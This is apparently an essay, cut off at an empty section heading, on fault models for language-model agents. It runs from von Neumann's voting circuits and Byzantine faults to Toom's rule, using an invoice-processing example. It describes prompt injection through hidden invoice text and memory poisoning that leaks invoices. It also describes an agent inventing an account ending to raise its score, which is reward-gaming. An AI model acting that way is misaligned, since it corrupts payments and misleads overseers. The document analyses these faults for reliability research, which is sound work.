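# Random, Byzantine and adversarial fault models for errors by AI agents

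## What a fault model says about an agent

A fault model describes how the parts of a system may fail. Engineers choose one before they claim that a system can tolerate failures, because the claim depends on the kind of failure. In the 1950s John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable circuit from unreliable gates, provided that each gate fails at random and rarely enough. Later theorists studied Byzantine faults, in which a component may do anything, including send conflicting information to different observers, and proved that a system needs at least 3f+1 components to tolerate f with such faults. Researchers now apply both theories to agents built on language models, but the fit is uneven because an agent can err for several reasons. It may err by chance, through a habit that every copy of it shares, because an attacker planted text in its input, or in pursuit of an aim that nobody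 gave it.

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step it reads some input, chooses an action, such as opening a file or filling in a form, and reads the result. Ordinary software around the model assembles its input, runs the tools and keeps track of the task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness and counts it as part of the agent. Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 supplier invoices and has it copy the bank details from each into a payments system, one invoice per step.

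### Why two runs differ

An agent that processes the same invoices twice may produce different records. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the draw. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, which should make every run identical.

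In practice it doesn't, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in one batch, and the size of the batch, which varies with the load, affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. One user's output therefore depends on how busy the server is. A tiny numerical difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and everything the agent does afterwards builds on that choice.

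An agent's results can vary widely between attempts at the same task. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) had agents repeat tasks on a desktop computer. One agent, running on GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% of them all ten times. Removing the randomness from sampling made two of three smaller models more consistent and the third less so. Some of the inconsistency came from vague instructions. When the researchers rewrote these to make the criteria for success explicit, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent could be expected to solve three times in a row rose from 45% to 58%.

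### Errors over many steps

A fault occurs when a component does not do what it should, and an error is the wrong value or action that results. If an agent misreads an invoice, the misreading is the fault and the wrong account number in the payments system is the error. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a fault slightly differently in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, the standard reference for these terms, as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. This wording fits because people usually see the error first and then have to work out the fault.

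The error rate ε is the probability that a component errs on one step. If ε is the same at every step, and an error at one step tells us nothing about the others, the chance of getting through n steps without any error is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, an agent completes 100 steps without error 37% of the time, and the chance drops below one half at step 69. The chance of getting all 1,000 invoices right is about 4 in 100,000, and the company should expect ten wrong records. For an even chance of no errors in the batch, the error rate would have to be about 0.07%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the number of steps an agent can complete with probability s, which is ln s / ln(1−ε). When the error rate ε is small, halving it roughly doubles the length of job the agent can manage, so a small improvement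 per step can matter a great deal over a thousand steps.

The formula assumes a constant error rate, independence between steps and no repair of earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues tested how well these assumptions hold for real models, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs words with numbers. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best one in this test had made an error in more than half of its runs. The researchers then inserted wrong answers into the transcript as though the model had given them earlier. The more they inserted, the worse the model did at turn 100. Earlier errors can therefore make later ones more likely, at least in models that answer straight away, though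 models that write out their reasoning first were largely unaffected.

Repairing errors makes a run more likely to survive. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with made-up numbers. If a run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and a run carrying an error has a 5% chance per step of failing for good, about a tenth of runs survive 100 steps. If a run carrying an error also has a 25% chance per step of repairing it, about six tenths survive. This kind of repair can't undo a payment that has already gone to the wrong account. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independent compounding only as a useful null model, since real runs tend either to go fine or to fail completely. That seems right, because the formula shows why a small ε matters but is a poor forecast for any particular agent.

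### Replicas, votes and the four questions

One remedy for errors is to give the same task to several components, called replicas, and compare their outputs. In a majority vote, the system accepts an answer only if more than half of the replicas give it.

Suppose the company runs three replicas of the invoice agent, each with an error rate ε of 1%. The vote can produce a wrong record only if at least two replicas err on the same invoice. If their faults are independent, the probability of that is 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 0.03%, and the expected number of wrong records in the batch falls from ten to at most 0.3. If the replicas instead always make the same errors on the same invoices, with the same error rate, number of replicas and voting rule, the vote passes every error. The company then pays for three replicas and still gets ten wrong records.

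A fault model has to specify where faults can occur, what a faulty component may do, how many faults there may be, and how they depend on each other. Written models often cover only some of this. Kopetz (2004), for example, describes a "fault hypothesis" as the assumptions about the types and number of faults.

Where faults arise is easy to overlook. A calculation like the one above assumes that every fault is inside the replicas, that the program counting the votes works, and that the invoices are what they seem. Faults can also come from outside the system. Avižienis and colleagues point out that an external fault can do harm only through a vulnerability, an internal fault that the system already has. A line of hostile text on an invoice can harm an agent, but not a photocopier, because the agent may follow the text as an instruction when it should only read it as data.

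The mildest assumption about what a faulty component may do is that it crashes, meaning it stops and gives no answer. *Fault Tolerance in Cellular Automata at High Fault Rates* (Pippenger and McCann, 2007) notes that a logic gate with a binary output can be wrong in one way, by giving the opposite value. An agent that fills in an eight-digit account number can be wrong in 99,999,999 ways. A Byzantine agent can make any of these errors, and can also report one number to the payments system and another to the auditor.

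A fault model can limit the number of faults by setting a maximum, f, on faulty replicas, or it can give each component a probability of failing without capping the total. Three wrong replicas on one invoice fall outside a model with f = 1, but a model that gives each replica an independent 1% chance of being wrong includes that case, with a probability of one in a million.

Dependence between faults causes the most trouble with agents. Faults are independent if the occurrence of one does not change the probability of another. Avižienis and colleagues contrast them with related faults, which have a common cause and generally lead to similar errors. Voting detects errors through differences between outputs, so it can miss similar ones. In the desktop tests, the GPT-5 agent succeeded in 57.6% of single runs. If every run on every task were independent and had that probability of success, three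 runs in a row would succeed 19% of the time. The measured figure was 45%, because failures were concentrated on particular tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random equally often.

Faults can also depend on each other across time. Pippenger and McCann describe a grid of cells that together store a single bit. Each cell repeatedly takes the majority value among itself and two neighbours. The grid can hold the bit forever if faults come and go independently and are rare enough, but it cannot if some cells are also permanently defective, however rare those cells are.

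### A guarantee is a conditional statement

Any proof that a system tolerates faults has the form "if the faults are as the model describes, the system works". When the "if" part is false the guarantee is void. The system may still work, but the proof is no longer a reason to think so. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, puts this as an equation, in which X stands for the assumptions:

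$$\Pr(\text{works}) = \Pr(\text{works} \mid X)\times\Pr(X) + \text{remainder}$$

The remainder covers the lucky cases in which X is false and the system still works. A proof can raise the probability that the system works when X is true to 1, but it doesn't change the probability that X is true, which Powell calls the coverage of the assumption. Excluding the lucky cases, the probability that the system works is therefore at most the probability that X is true.

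Assuming the worst about faults can make a system less reliable, as Powell's example shows. Each unit in it fails once in five years on average, the mission lasts ten hours, and the design has to survive one fault. If units only ever crash, two are enough, and the chance of losing both is about 5 in 100 million. If a faulty unit may do anything, the design needs four. The chance that two or more of them fail is about 3 in 10 million, six times higher, because there are more units to fail. With these figures, the four-unit design is more reliable only if more than about 6 faults in 10,000 are something other than a crash.

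Designers of agent systems also choose a fault model, sometimes in passing. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a design in which several agents vote on each small step of a task, treats a model's errors as crash faults, "incorrect but not adversarial", and so uses 2f+1 agents instead of 3f+1 to tolerate f faulty ones. The label is odd, because a mistaken agent gives a wrong answer, whereas a crashed component gives none. If the vote counter is trustworthy, 2f+1 agents are still enough, since f+1 correct answers outvote f wrong ones whatever caused the errors. But this guarantee requires that no more than f agents err on the same step, and calling the errors crash faults does not make that more likely.

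Test results also apply only to the kinds of fault tested. Rabanser and colleagues measured 15 models under repeated runs, reworded prompts and broken tools, and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They deliberately left out adversarial attacks, so a good score on their measures is evidence of how an agent handles ordinary invoices, but not invoices that somebody has tampered with.

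### One wrong record, four possible faults

If an invoice shows an account number ending in 47 and the record in the payments system ends in 74, at least four different faults could have produced the mismatch.

- The agent swapped two digits. It does this now and then, on no particular invoice, and would probably get this one right on a second try.
- The supplier's bank puts the digit for the account type just before the last digit. Most of the formats in the model's training data end with that digit, so the model moves it to the end. Every copy of the model would do the same, on every invoice from that bank.
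- Somebody planted a line of white text on the invoice, to the effect that the supplier has a new account ending in 74, and the agent obeyed it. This is prompt injection.
- The scan was too blurry to read. The agent first marked the record as unreadable, then overwrote the mark with an invented ending, because only completed records count towards its score. This is goal-directed deviation: the agent departs from its task in a way that consistently serves some other aim.

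The four records are identical in the database. A vote among three copies of the agent would almost certainly correct the swapped digits, but it would confirm the misread format, because all three copies would misread it the same way.

Like the database, other agents in the system cannot tell why an agent went wrong. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) separates agents that follow the rules but make mistakes from agents that act against the rules, and assumes that the remaining agents cannot tell which is which. In real logs, too, the same symptom can have different causes. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs back to the first error. In 44 of them, the visible symptom was a check that passed something it should have rejected. These 44 failures began with 16 bad decisions, 16 fabrications, 6 garbled handovers between agents, 4 misread observations and 2 defective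 task descriptions. A language model did the tracing and nobody has compared its labels with a human's, so the exact split is unreliable, but many of the labels would have to be wrong for all 44 failures to have the same kind of origin.

Evidence from outside the record narrows the possible causes. If a second run on the same invoice gives 47, a chance slip is more likely, but an agent that invents endings only some of the time could also give 47. Checking other invoices from the same bank would reveal the misread format, and searching the file would reveal the white text. The invented ending is the hardest to catch, but the log should contain a record of the agent overwriting its own mark if the agent cannot also edit the log.

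## Independent random faults: von Neumann's model

An agent that occasionally swaps two digits on an invoice, with no pattern to which invoices are affected, fits the oldest of the fault models. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, assumed that each component of a circuit fails on each operation with probability exactly ε, independently of the state of the rest of the circuit and of other failures. His components were idealised relays or nerve cells with a single output, either on or off, so a fault reverses the output. The wires never fail, and any number of components can fail at once.

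Von Neumann chose this assumption because it was simple. In the same lectures he called a constant ε unrealistic and described a more general and realistic assumption, which later theorists took up. A component's chance of failing, like an agent's, may depend on its inputs, history and surroundings, and may differ from one component or agent to the next.

His model also requires ε to be at most one half. This is no real restriction for a circuit, because a component with two possible outputs that is wrong 90% of the time can be used to compute the opposite function, and it will be right 90% of the time. An agent that gets 90% of account numbers wrong can't be used this way, because a wrong number doesn't reveal the right one.

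If nothing corrects the errors, they accumulate. Von Neumann's example is a component that stores one bit by feeding its output back to its own input. If the bit is right at the start, the probability that it is still right after s cycles is

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-2\varepsilon)^s$$

If the error probability ε is 1% per cycle, the probability that the stored bit is still correct falls to 57% after 100 cycles and keeps falling towards 50%. The bit eventually becomes unrelated to the input. Von Neumann considered this the real danger, because the output becomes irrelevant rather than reliably false.

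### A vote by an unreliable component

Von Neumann's remedy is to build the circuit three times and feed the three outputs into a majority component, which outputs whatever value at least two of its inputs carry. Like the other components, it fails with probability ε. Let η be the probability that each input is wrong. If input errors are independent, at least two inputs are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, as with the three invoice agents.

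The output is wrong if most inputs are wrong and the majority component works, or if most inputs are right and it fails. Adding the two cases gives the new error probability η*:

$$\eta^* = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2-2\eta^3)$$

The same step can be repeated, with three copies of the whole arrangement feeding another vote. If ε is 0.01 and the inputs start out wrong with probability 0.1, the error falls to 0.037 after one vote, 0.014 after two and 0.0106 after three, and eventually settles at 0.0103. It can't go below ε, because the component that takes the final vote itself fails with probability ε.

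To find where repeated voting ends up, set η* equal to η. One solution is always η = ½, a coin toss. Dividing that solution out leaves a quadratic equation with the solutions

$$\eta = \tfrac12\left(1 \pm \sqrt{\frac{1-6\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}}\right)$$

These are real numbers other than ½ only if ε is below 1/6. Any starting error below ½ then moves to the smaller solution, which is roughly ε + 3ε². At 1/6 or above, each vote adds more error than it removes, and the error drifts towards ½, which is no better than a coin toss. With ε = 0.2, an error of 0.1 grows to 0.22, then 0.27, then 0.31.

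All of this needs the inputs to err independently. Suppose the three inputs always err together. The vote then passes on whatever value they share, and the formula becomes

$$\eta^* = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\eta$$

Three inputs that always agree are really one input, so the error grows as it does in the one-bit memory, from 0.1 to 0.108 after one vote, 0.17 after ten and 0.45 after a hundred. The result is worse if a random pair of the three errs together 15% of the time. Each input is still wrong only 10% of the time, but even a majority component that never fails gives the wrong output 15% of the time.

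### Bundles of wires

The calculation also assumes that the three inputs carry the same value when nothing has gone wrong. This is true of a vote, but most components of a circuit combine different values to compute something new. One wrong input may then make the output wrong, and the error can rise to ε + 3η. Von Neumann therefore put a round of voting before every computing step, so that voting removes error faster than computation adds it. His proof that this works for any circuit requires ε to be below 0.73%. He noted that extra rounds of voting would allow a higher ε, but the method cannot work above 1/6.

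The construction is impractical because it roughly triples the number of components for every layer of the circuit. A computation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ components, which von Neumann reckoned was more than the number of electrons in the universe. Reliability is also limited because, in any design, each output comes from some last component, and the whole circuit can't be more reliable than that component.

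Multiplexing avoids both problems by replacing each wire with a bundle of N wires and each component with N components working in parallel. A bundle represents 1 if at least 93% of its wires are on and 0 if at most 7% are on. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. A few faulty components then can't change the value a bundle represents.

Computing on bundles still spreads errors. If two bundles each have a few per cent of their wires wrong, the share of wrong wires in the result may be about the sum of the two. A restoring stage therefore follows each computing stage. It shuffles the wires, groups them in threes and takes a majority within each group. If 10% of the wires were wrong before, about 2.8% are wrong afterwards, plus any errors the restoring components add. Without the shuffle, wires that have just come from the same component, and so are right or wrong together, could end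 up in the same group, and the majority could repeat their error.

Von Neumann calculated that multiplexing works for circuits made of a standard two-input component if ε is below about 1.07%. With ε at 0.5%, the chance that a multiplexed operation malfunctions is about 3% with 1,000 wires per bundle, around 5 in a million with 5,000, and 2 or 3 in ten billion with 10,000. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. He judged this impractical for the machines of his day, though perhaps not for a brain.

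Hajek and Weller proved in 1991 that no design using three-input components can beat a threshold of 1/6, at least in circuits where each output feeds only one other component. They also found that such circuits can work at any ε below 1/6 if ε is constant and precisely known. In 2003 Evans and Schulman extended the result to components with any odd number of inputs. The threshold is about 23% with five inputs and approaches one half as the number of inputs grows.

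### From circuits to agents

Unlike the voting components in von Neumann's circuits, the program that counts agents' votes is ordinary software, which makes practically no random errors. Setting ε to zero in the voting formula leaves 3η² − 2η³, which is smaller than η whenever η is below one half. The floor on the error rate disappears, and the threshold rises from 1/6 to 1/2. Multiplexing is therefore unnecessary. It would also not suit the payments system, which needs one account number rather than a bundle of 14,000.

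The advantage is lost if a language model makes the final choice. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, a program groups answers by similarity of meaning, so that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same, and a language model then picks the best answer from the largest group. Two account numbers that differ only in their last two digits could easily end up in the same group. A single model call would then choose between them, and the reliability of that last component would again limit the reliability of the whole system.

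### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports a striking success of voting among agents. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER got all of them right.

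MAKER uses a separate call to the model for each move. Each call gives the model the rules, a procedure for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position. The model replies with one move and the resulting position. No call includes the full history, so past mistakes can't build up in a transcript and make later ones more likely, unlike in the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues. The model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before it answers.

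For each move, MAKER collects answers until one of them is three votes ahead of every other. Suppose the right answer has probability p and a single wrong answer has the rest. For every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, there is a mirror-image sequence, with right and wrong exchanged, that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first is more probable than the second by a factor of (p/(1−p))ᵏ, so the right answer wins with probability

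$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

At an error rate of one in a thousand, about the model's rate when its answers were short, a run with no voting would almost certainly fail at some step. Requiring a lead of two votes would give about a 35% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three would give 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

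Before counting answers, MAKER also discards any that run past 750 tokens or break the required format, and asks again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. In one of them, the model misread the position, found three legal moves where the procedure should have allowed only one, and repeated its reasoning until it ran out of space.

The run needed at least three calls per move, or over 3.1 million in all. The total was probably not much higher, because few moves needed more than three. The researchers estimated that their choice of model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. Breaking the task into single moves also kept the cost down. If one call produced many moves, a vote would count only when whole sequences matched, and the expected cost would rise exponentially with sequence length.

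Before the full run, the researchers tried the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it got no move wrong both times. They took this as a sign that errors were sufficiently unrelated, but it is weak evidence. At one error per thousand moves, two independent runs would share an error in only about one such trial in a hundred, and two moderately dependent runs could easily share none.

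The full run was a better test of independence, and it showed that the errors were not independent. If they had been, and all moves had been equally hard, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two moves at most. Both were wrong on many more when the researchers kept long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such answers reduced the number, which suggests that discarding them helped more by removing shared errors than by lowering the average error rate.

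Move 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce, the model mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top one and so moved the wrong disk. It wrote down the resulting position in two different ways, and because MAKER counts a move and its resulting position as one answer, the votes for this mistake were split between two answers. The right answer won, and extra samples taken afterwards confirmed that it was the more common one.

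MAKER is good evidence that voting can remove a model's random errors over a very long task. The task suited voting unusually well because the prompt supplied the procedure and every move had exactly one right answer. Reading an invoice also has one right answer, but deciding whether to pay a disputed invoice does not.

### How many votes a step needs

The formula for MAKER's vote allows only one wrong answer. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove a more general result for a plurality vote, in which the most common answer wins even if it has less than half the votes. Take a task of n steps in which an error at any step ruins the result. At each step, suppose there are at most A possible wrong answers, and the right answer is more probable than each of them by at least γ. If the samples at a step are independent, the whole task fails with probability at most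 δ as long as each step gets

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\gamma^2}\ln\frac{An}{\delta}$$

votes. The proof compares the right answer with one wrong answer at a time. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the chance that a given wrong answer gets at least as many votes as the right one is at most exp(−mγ²/2). Adding this up over A wrong answers and n steps gives the result.

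The number of votes needed depends far more on the gap γ than on the number of possible wrong answers. Suppose the right account number has a probability of 60% on each of 1,000 invoices, no wrong number has more than 30%, and the company accepts a 1% chance of any error in the batch. With ten possible wrong numbers per invoice, the theorem guarantees this with about 310 votes per invoice. With all 99,999,999 possible wrong numbers, the figure rises to about 670. But if the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 10, the number of votes rises ninefold. These figures cover the worst case, and a real vote would usually need fewer.

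Counting the votes in some other way won't help much. The same researchers constructed tasks with two possible answers per step on which every method that only samples the current step, with no feedback on whether it was right and no way to go back, needs an average of at least

$$\frac{n}{4\gamma^2}\ln\frac{n}{8\delta}$$

calls in total. For a given gap, this grows with n and δ in the same way as the number that plurality voting uses.

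The theorem requires the right answer to be the model's most probable answer at every step, but the model need not be right more than half the time. For example, a right answer with a probability of 40% wins in the end if no wrong answer has a probability above 10%.

### What a random seed makes independent

*The Six Sigma Agent* bases its guarantee on three assumptions. First, calls to a model with different random seeds (the numbers that initialize its random draws) err independently. Second, each call is wrong less than half the time. Third, erring agents rarely give the same wrong answer. With M possible outputs, the chance that several erring agents all agree is at most 1/(M−1). Under the first two assumptions, five agents with an error rate of 5% would produce a wrong majority 0.12% of the time, and 13 agents about once in a million. The rate for 13 agents would beat the paper's target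 of 3.4 errors per million, the "six sigma" standard from manufacturing.

The assumption about agreement is far too optimistic for invoices. With eight-digit account numbers, it implies that two erring agents agree one time in 99,999,999. But if each agent swaps a random pair of neighbouring digits, and no two neighbouring digits are equal, they produce the same wrong number one time in seven, because there are only seven pairs to swap. The calculation for a majority vote doesn't depend on this assumption, because it already counts every wrong majority as a failure.

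It does need independence, and the paper's own measurements contradict that. They put the correlation between errors, which is 0 for independent agents and 1 for agents that always err together, at 0.42 for repeated runs of one model. More randomness in sampling lowered it to 0.18, and using models from different families lowered it further. The paper models a correlation ρ by supposing that the agents all share one outcome with probability ρ and err independently otherwise. For agents with error rate p, the vote then fails with probability

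$$(1-\rho)\,P_{\text{independent}} + \rho\,p$$

With ρ = 0.18 and p = 5%, five agents fail about 1% of the time and 13 agents about 0.9%. Adding eight agents barely lowers the failure rate, which is still more than 2,000 times the target. The paper rearranges this formula incorrectly and so concludes that its system could tolerate a correlation of 0.99. The correct maximum for 13 agents is about 0.00005.

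Even 1% may be too optimistic, since other kinds of dependence with the same correlation cause more failures. Suppose each task has its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a common choice for modelling varying probabilities) with the same mean of 5% and the same correlation of 0.18. A majority of five agents is then wrong 1.8% of the time.

When several replicas read the same invoice with the same prompt but different seeds, their random draws are independent, so one replica's error doesn't affect another's chance of error on that invoice. Across a batch of invoices, however, their errors are not independent, because some invoices are harder for all the replicas. If one replica gets an invoice wrong, that invoice is more likely to be a hard one, and the other replicas are then more likely to get it wrong too.

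The table compares five batches of 1,000 invoices. In each batch a single agent makes ten errors on average, but the errors are spread differently. The figures assume that replicas that misread an invoice all give the same wrong number.

| Invoices at risk of error | Chance of error on each | Expected errors, one agent | Expected errors, 3 votes | Expected errors, 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
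| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 25 | 40% | 10 | 8.8 | 0.5 |
| 15 | two in three | 10 | 11.1 | 15 |
| 10 | 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The average error rate doesn't distinguish these batches, and Zhao and colleagues found uneven error rates in a real model. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 arithmetic steps on 16-digit numbers, and its average error rate was about 4.9% per step. Assuming every step had this error rate, they forecast that 45% of chains would succeed without voting, and 51 out of 100 did. The forecast was about right even though the assumption was wrong, because the error rate varied sharply from step to step when they sampled the same steps repeatedly. A model that allowed for this variation described new failures much better.

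Voting still worked on the six chains where it was tested. With 15 votes per step, GPT-6 Astra solved all six, a total of 96 steps, where single answers would have produced about five errors. The right answer was evidently the most common one on those steps. The sample is too small to show much about longer tasks, because even with a true error rate of 3% per step, voting would get all 96 steps right about one time in twenty.

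As the number of votes grows, the winner becomes whichever answer the model gives most often for that input. Voting therefore corrects the swapped digits but not the misread bank format, even if the model sometimes reads that format correctly. If it gives the misread number 55% of the time and the right one 45%, a single agent is right 45% of the time, a vote of 101 replicas about 16%, and a vote of 1,001 less than 0.1%. *The Six Sigma Agent* assumes that errors are diverse, which is false when all its agents share a bias. It also reports that voting cannot correct such a bias, but presents this as confirming the assumption.

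## Random faults whose effects an adversary chooses

Besides a constant error rate, von Neumann described a more realistic assumption, under which faults may depend on the state of the network and on each other, as long as a component fails with probability at most ε in every state. For the invoice agent, the state includes the invoice, anything the agent has stored from earlier work, and whether the other replicas have erred.

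An agent that gets 1% of invoices wrong may not meet this condition with ε = 1%. Its chance of error must be at most 1% on every invoice, including the hardest, even when the other replicas have got that invoice wrong. Any two replicas then err together with probability at most 1 in 10,000. Three replicas form three pairs, so a majority is wrong with probability at most 3 in 10,000, practically the same as with independent faults. *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata* (Gács, 1986) formally requires that, for any n places where an error could occur, the probability of errors at all of them is at most εⁿ.

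Pippenger and McCann express von Neumann's assumption using an adversary. Faults occur in each component independently with probability ε. An adversary who knows the inputs and the location of every fault, including future ones, then decides what each faulty component does. The adversary may leave a faulty component's output correct, but cannot affect components without a fault.

One reason for adding an adversary is that purely random faults could help a circuit by supplying random bits, which some algorithms can use to work better. An adversary can withhold that benefit. The model also gives some protection against inexact assumptions about randomness, since real faults are never exactly equally likely or completely independent.

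### What the adversary gains

Most constructions of reliable circuits work even against such an adversary, as Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues, in *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation*, point out. Von Neumann's repeated three-way vote, which tolerates random faults below 1/6, shows what the adversary costs. With random faults, a faulty voting component reverses its output, so it sometimes turns a wrong majority into a right answer. An adversary would never allow that. The output is therefore wrong whenever the voting component has a fault or most of its inputs are wrong:

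$$\eta^* = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)(3\eta^2-2\eta^3)$$

As before, η is the error probability of each input and η* that of the output. Setting them equal gives the solution η = 1 and a quadratic equation, 2η² − η + ε/(1−ε) = 0, which has real solutions only if ε is at most 1/9, compared with 1/6 for random faults. Below that threshold, small errors stay small. With ε at 1%, the error probability settles at about 1.03%, almost the same as with random faults. Above 1/9, the error probability climbs towards 1, so the output becomes reliably false instead of irrelevant.

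If ordinary software counts the votes, the threshold for a majority vote is one half in both models. An adversary does more harm to a plurality vote. A right answer with a probability of 40% wins only if the wrong answers are split, and the adversary who writes them will make them all match.

### Toom's rule

A memory is harder to protect than a single vote because it must hold its value while new faults keep occurring. The grid from the first section stores a bit using Toom's rule, under which each cell repeatedly takes the majority value among itself and its northern and eastern neighbours. The grid is square and infinite, and all its cells start with the same value. Toom proved that if faults are rare enough, the chance that any given cell is wrong stays below any chosen limit forever, even if an adversary controls the faulty cells.

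The rule corrects a square block of wrong cells starting from its north-east corner. The corner cell has two correct neighbours outside the block, so it becomes correct at the next step. The cells to its west and south can then be corrected in the same way, and a diagonal line of corrections moves towards the south-west. McCann (2007) notes in *Memory in Media with Manufacturing Faults* that a block n cells wide disappears within 2n steps if no new faults occur.

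Including more neighbours in the vote can make the memory less reliable. If each cell takes the majority among itself and all four neighbours, a two-by-two block of errors is never corrected, because each cell in the block counts three wrong votes out of five. McCann and Pippenger (2012), in *Fault Tolerance in Cellular Automata at Low Fault Rates*, show that symmetric voting of this kind fails on every regular tiling of the flat plane, however rare the faults are.

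Toom could analyse an all-knowing adversary because majority voting is monotone, meaning that changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. An adversary who wants to fill the grid with 1s should therefore set every faulty cell to 1, since an extra 1 can never hurt the attack later. Pippenger and McCann call this the greedy strategy. It reduces the problem to a random process in which every fault sets the cell to 1, so the analysis can ignore other strategies. This doesn't work for some other rules. In Conway's Game of Life, a live cell survives with three live neighbours but dies with four, so an adversary who wants live cells may have to leave some faulty cells dead.

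Toom also showed that a monotone rule on such a grid can withstand rare faults if it erases every finite island of errors. Otherwise, any fault rate above zero eventually destroys the memory. It is less clear how rare the faults must be. *Peierls bounds from random Toom contours* (Swart, Szabó and Toninelli, 2025) studies Toom's rule with every fault pushed in the harmful direction, and proves that the grid does not lose its original value completely at fault rates below 1 in 12,000. An earlier proof by the same researchers had reached only about 1 in 10 billion, while their simulations put the true limit near 5.3%. A theorem can therefore correctly establish that a threshold exists and still give a designer a figure hundreds of times too cautious.

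### Faults that last

In Toom's result, a faulty cell follows its rule again at the next step. Gács wrote in 1986 that permanent failures might matter more in practice, but that theorists had studied them less. McCann later added permanent faults to the temporary ones. Each cell has a small chance of being defective from the start, and the adversary controls defective cells permanently.

Toom's rule then fails. Every cell has a defective cell somewhere to its east, which the adversary keeps wrong. Eventually a passing fault makes the cell just west of the defective one wrong too. From then on, two of the three votes that decide that cell's state are wrong, its own and its eastern neighbour's, so it never recovers. The same then happens to the next cell to the west, and the line of errors grows until it reaches the original cell. If one cell in 1,000 is defective and passing faults strike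 each cell once in 1,000 steps, the errors take at most a million steps on average to reach it.

McCann proved that no monotone rule with two states per cell can avoid this failure on the flat square grid. McCann solves the problem in three dimensions by stacking infinitely many copies of the grid and having each cell take its three votes from the layer above instead of its own. Information then moves down one layer per step and never passes through the same cell twice, so a defective cell can corrupt a given piece of information only once, just as a temporary fault would. On the flat grid, a far more complicated rule with many states per cell can tolerate both kinds of fault.

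Faults that last for a fixed time are much less of a problem. McCann showed that any system that tolerates sufficiently rare one-step faults also tolerates longer ones, if those are even rarer. For example, if a system tolerates one-step faults at a rate of 1%, the proof guarantees that it tolerates three-step faults at rates below one in a million. But if new permanent faults keep appearing, they eventually overwhelm any system that nobody repairs.

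Agents with a long-term memory can suffer lasting faults too. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email falsely stating that the user prefers to have outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the preference might leak every invoice from then on.

To measure such effects, the researchers planted hostile text once, in the result of a single tool call, and then gave the agent ordinary tasks in fresh sessions. They counted only effects in those later sessions, where the text could act only through memory. All five memory systems they tested were susceptible, though to very different degrees. Sometimes the agent kept retrieving the original entry. Other times it acted on the entry and stored a record of what it had done. These records became new poisoned entries, much as one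 defective cell supports a growing line of errors, and deleting the original entry would not remove them.

Suppose an agent processes a batch of 1,000 invoices, and one invoice at a random position contains an instruction to change account numbers, which the agent obeys. If the agent has no memory between invoices, one record is wrong. If it stores the instruction and follows it for every later invoice, about 500 records are wrong on average.

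Deleting every memory entry after a fixed time would turn a permanent fault into a temporary one, unless the agent had copied the instruction into newer entries. The agent would also lose some of the benefit of having a memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that storing and retrieving information aggressively helps agents on long tasks but also exposes them to more poisoning, and that existing defences against prompt injection only partly address this problem.

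### When the adversary also chooses the places

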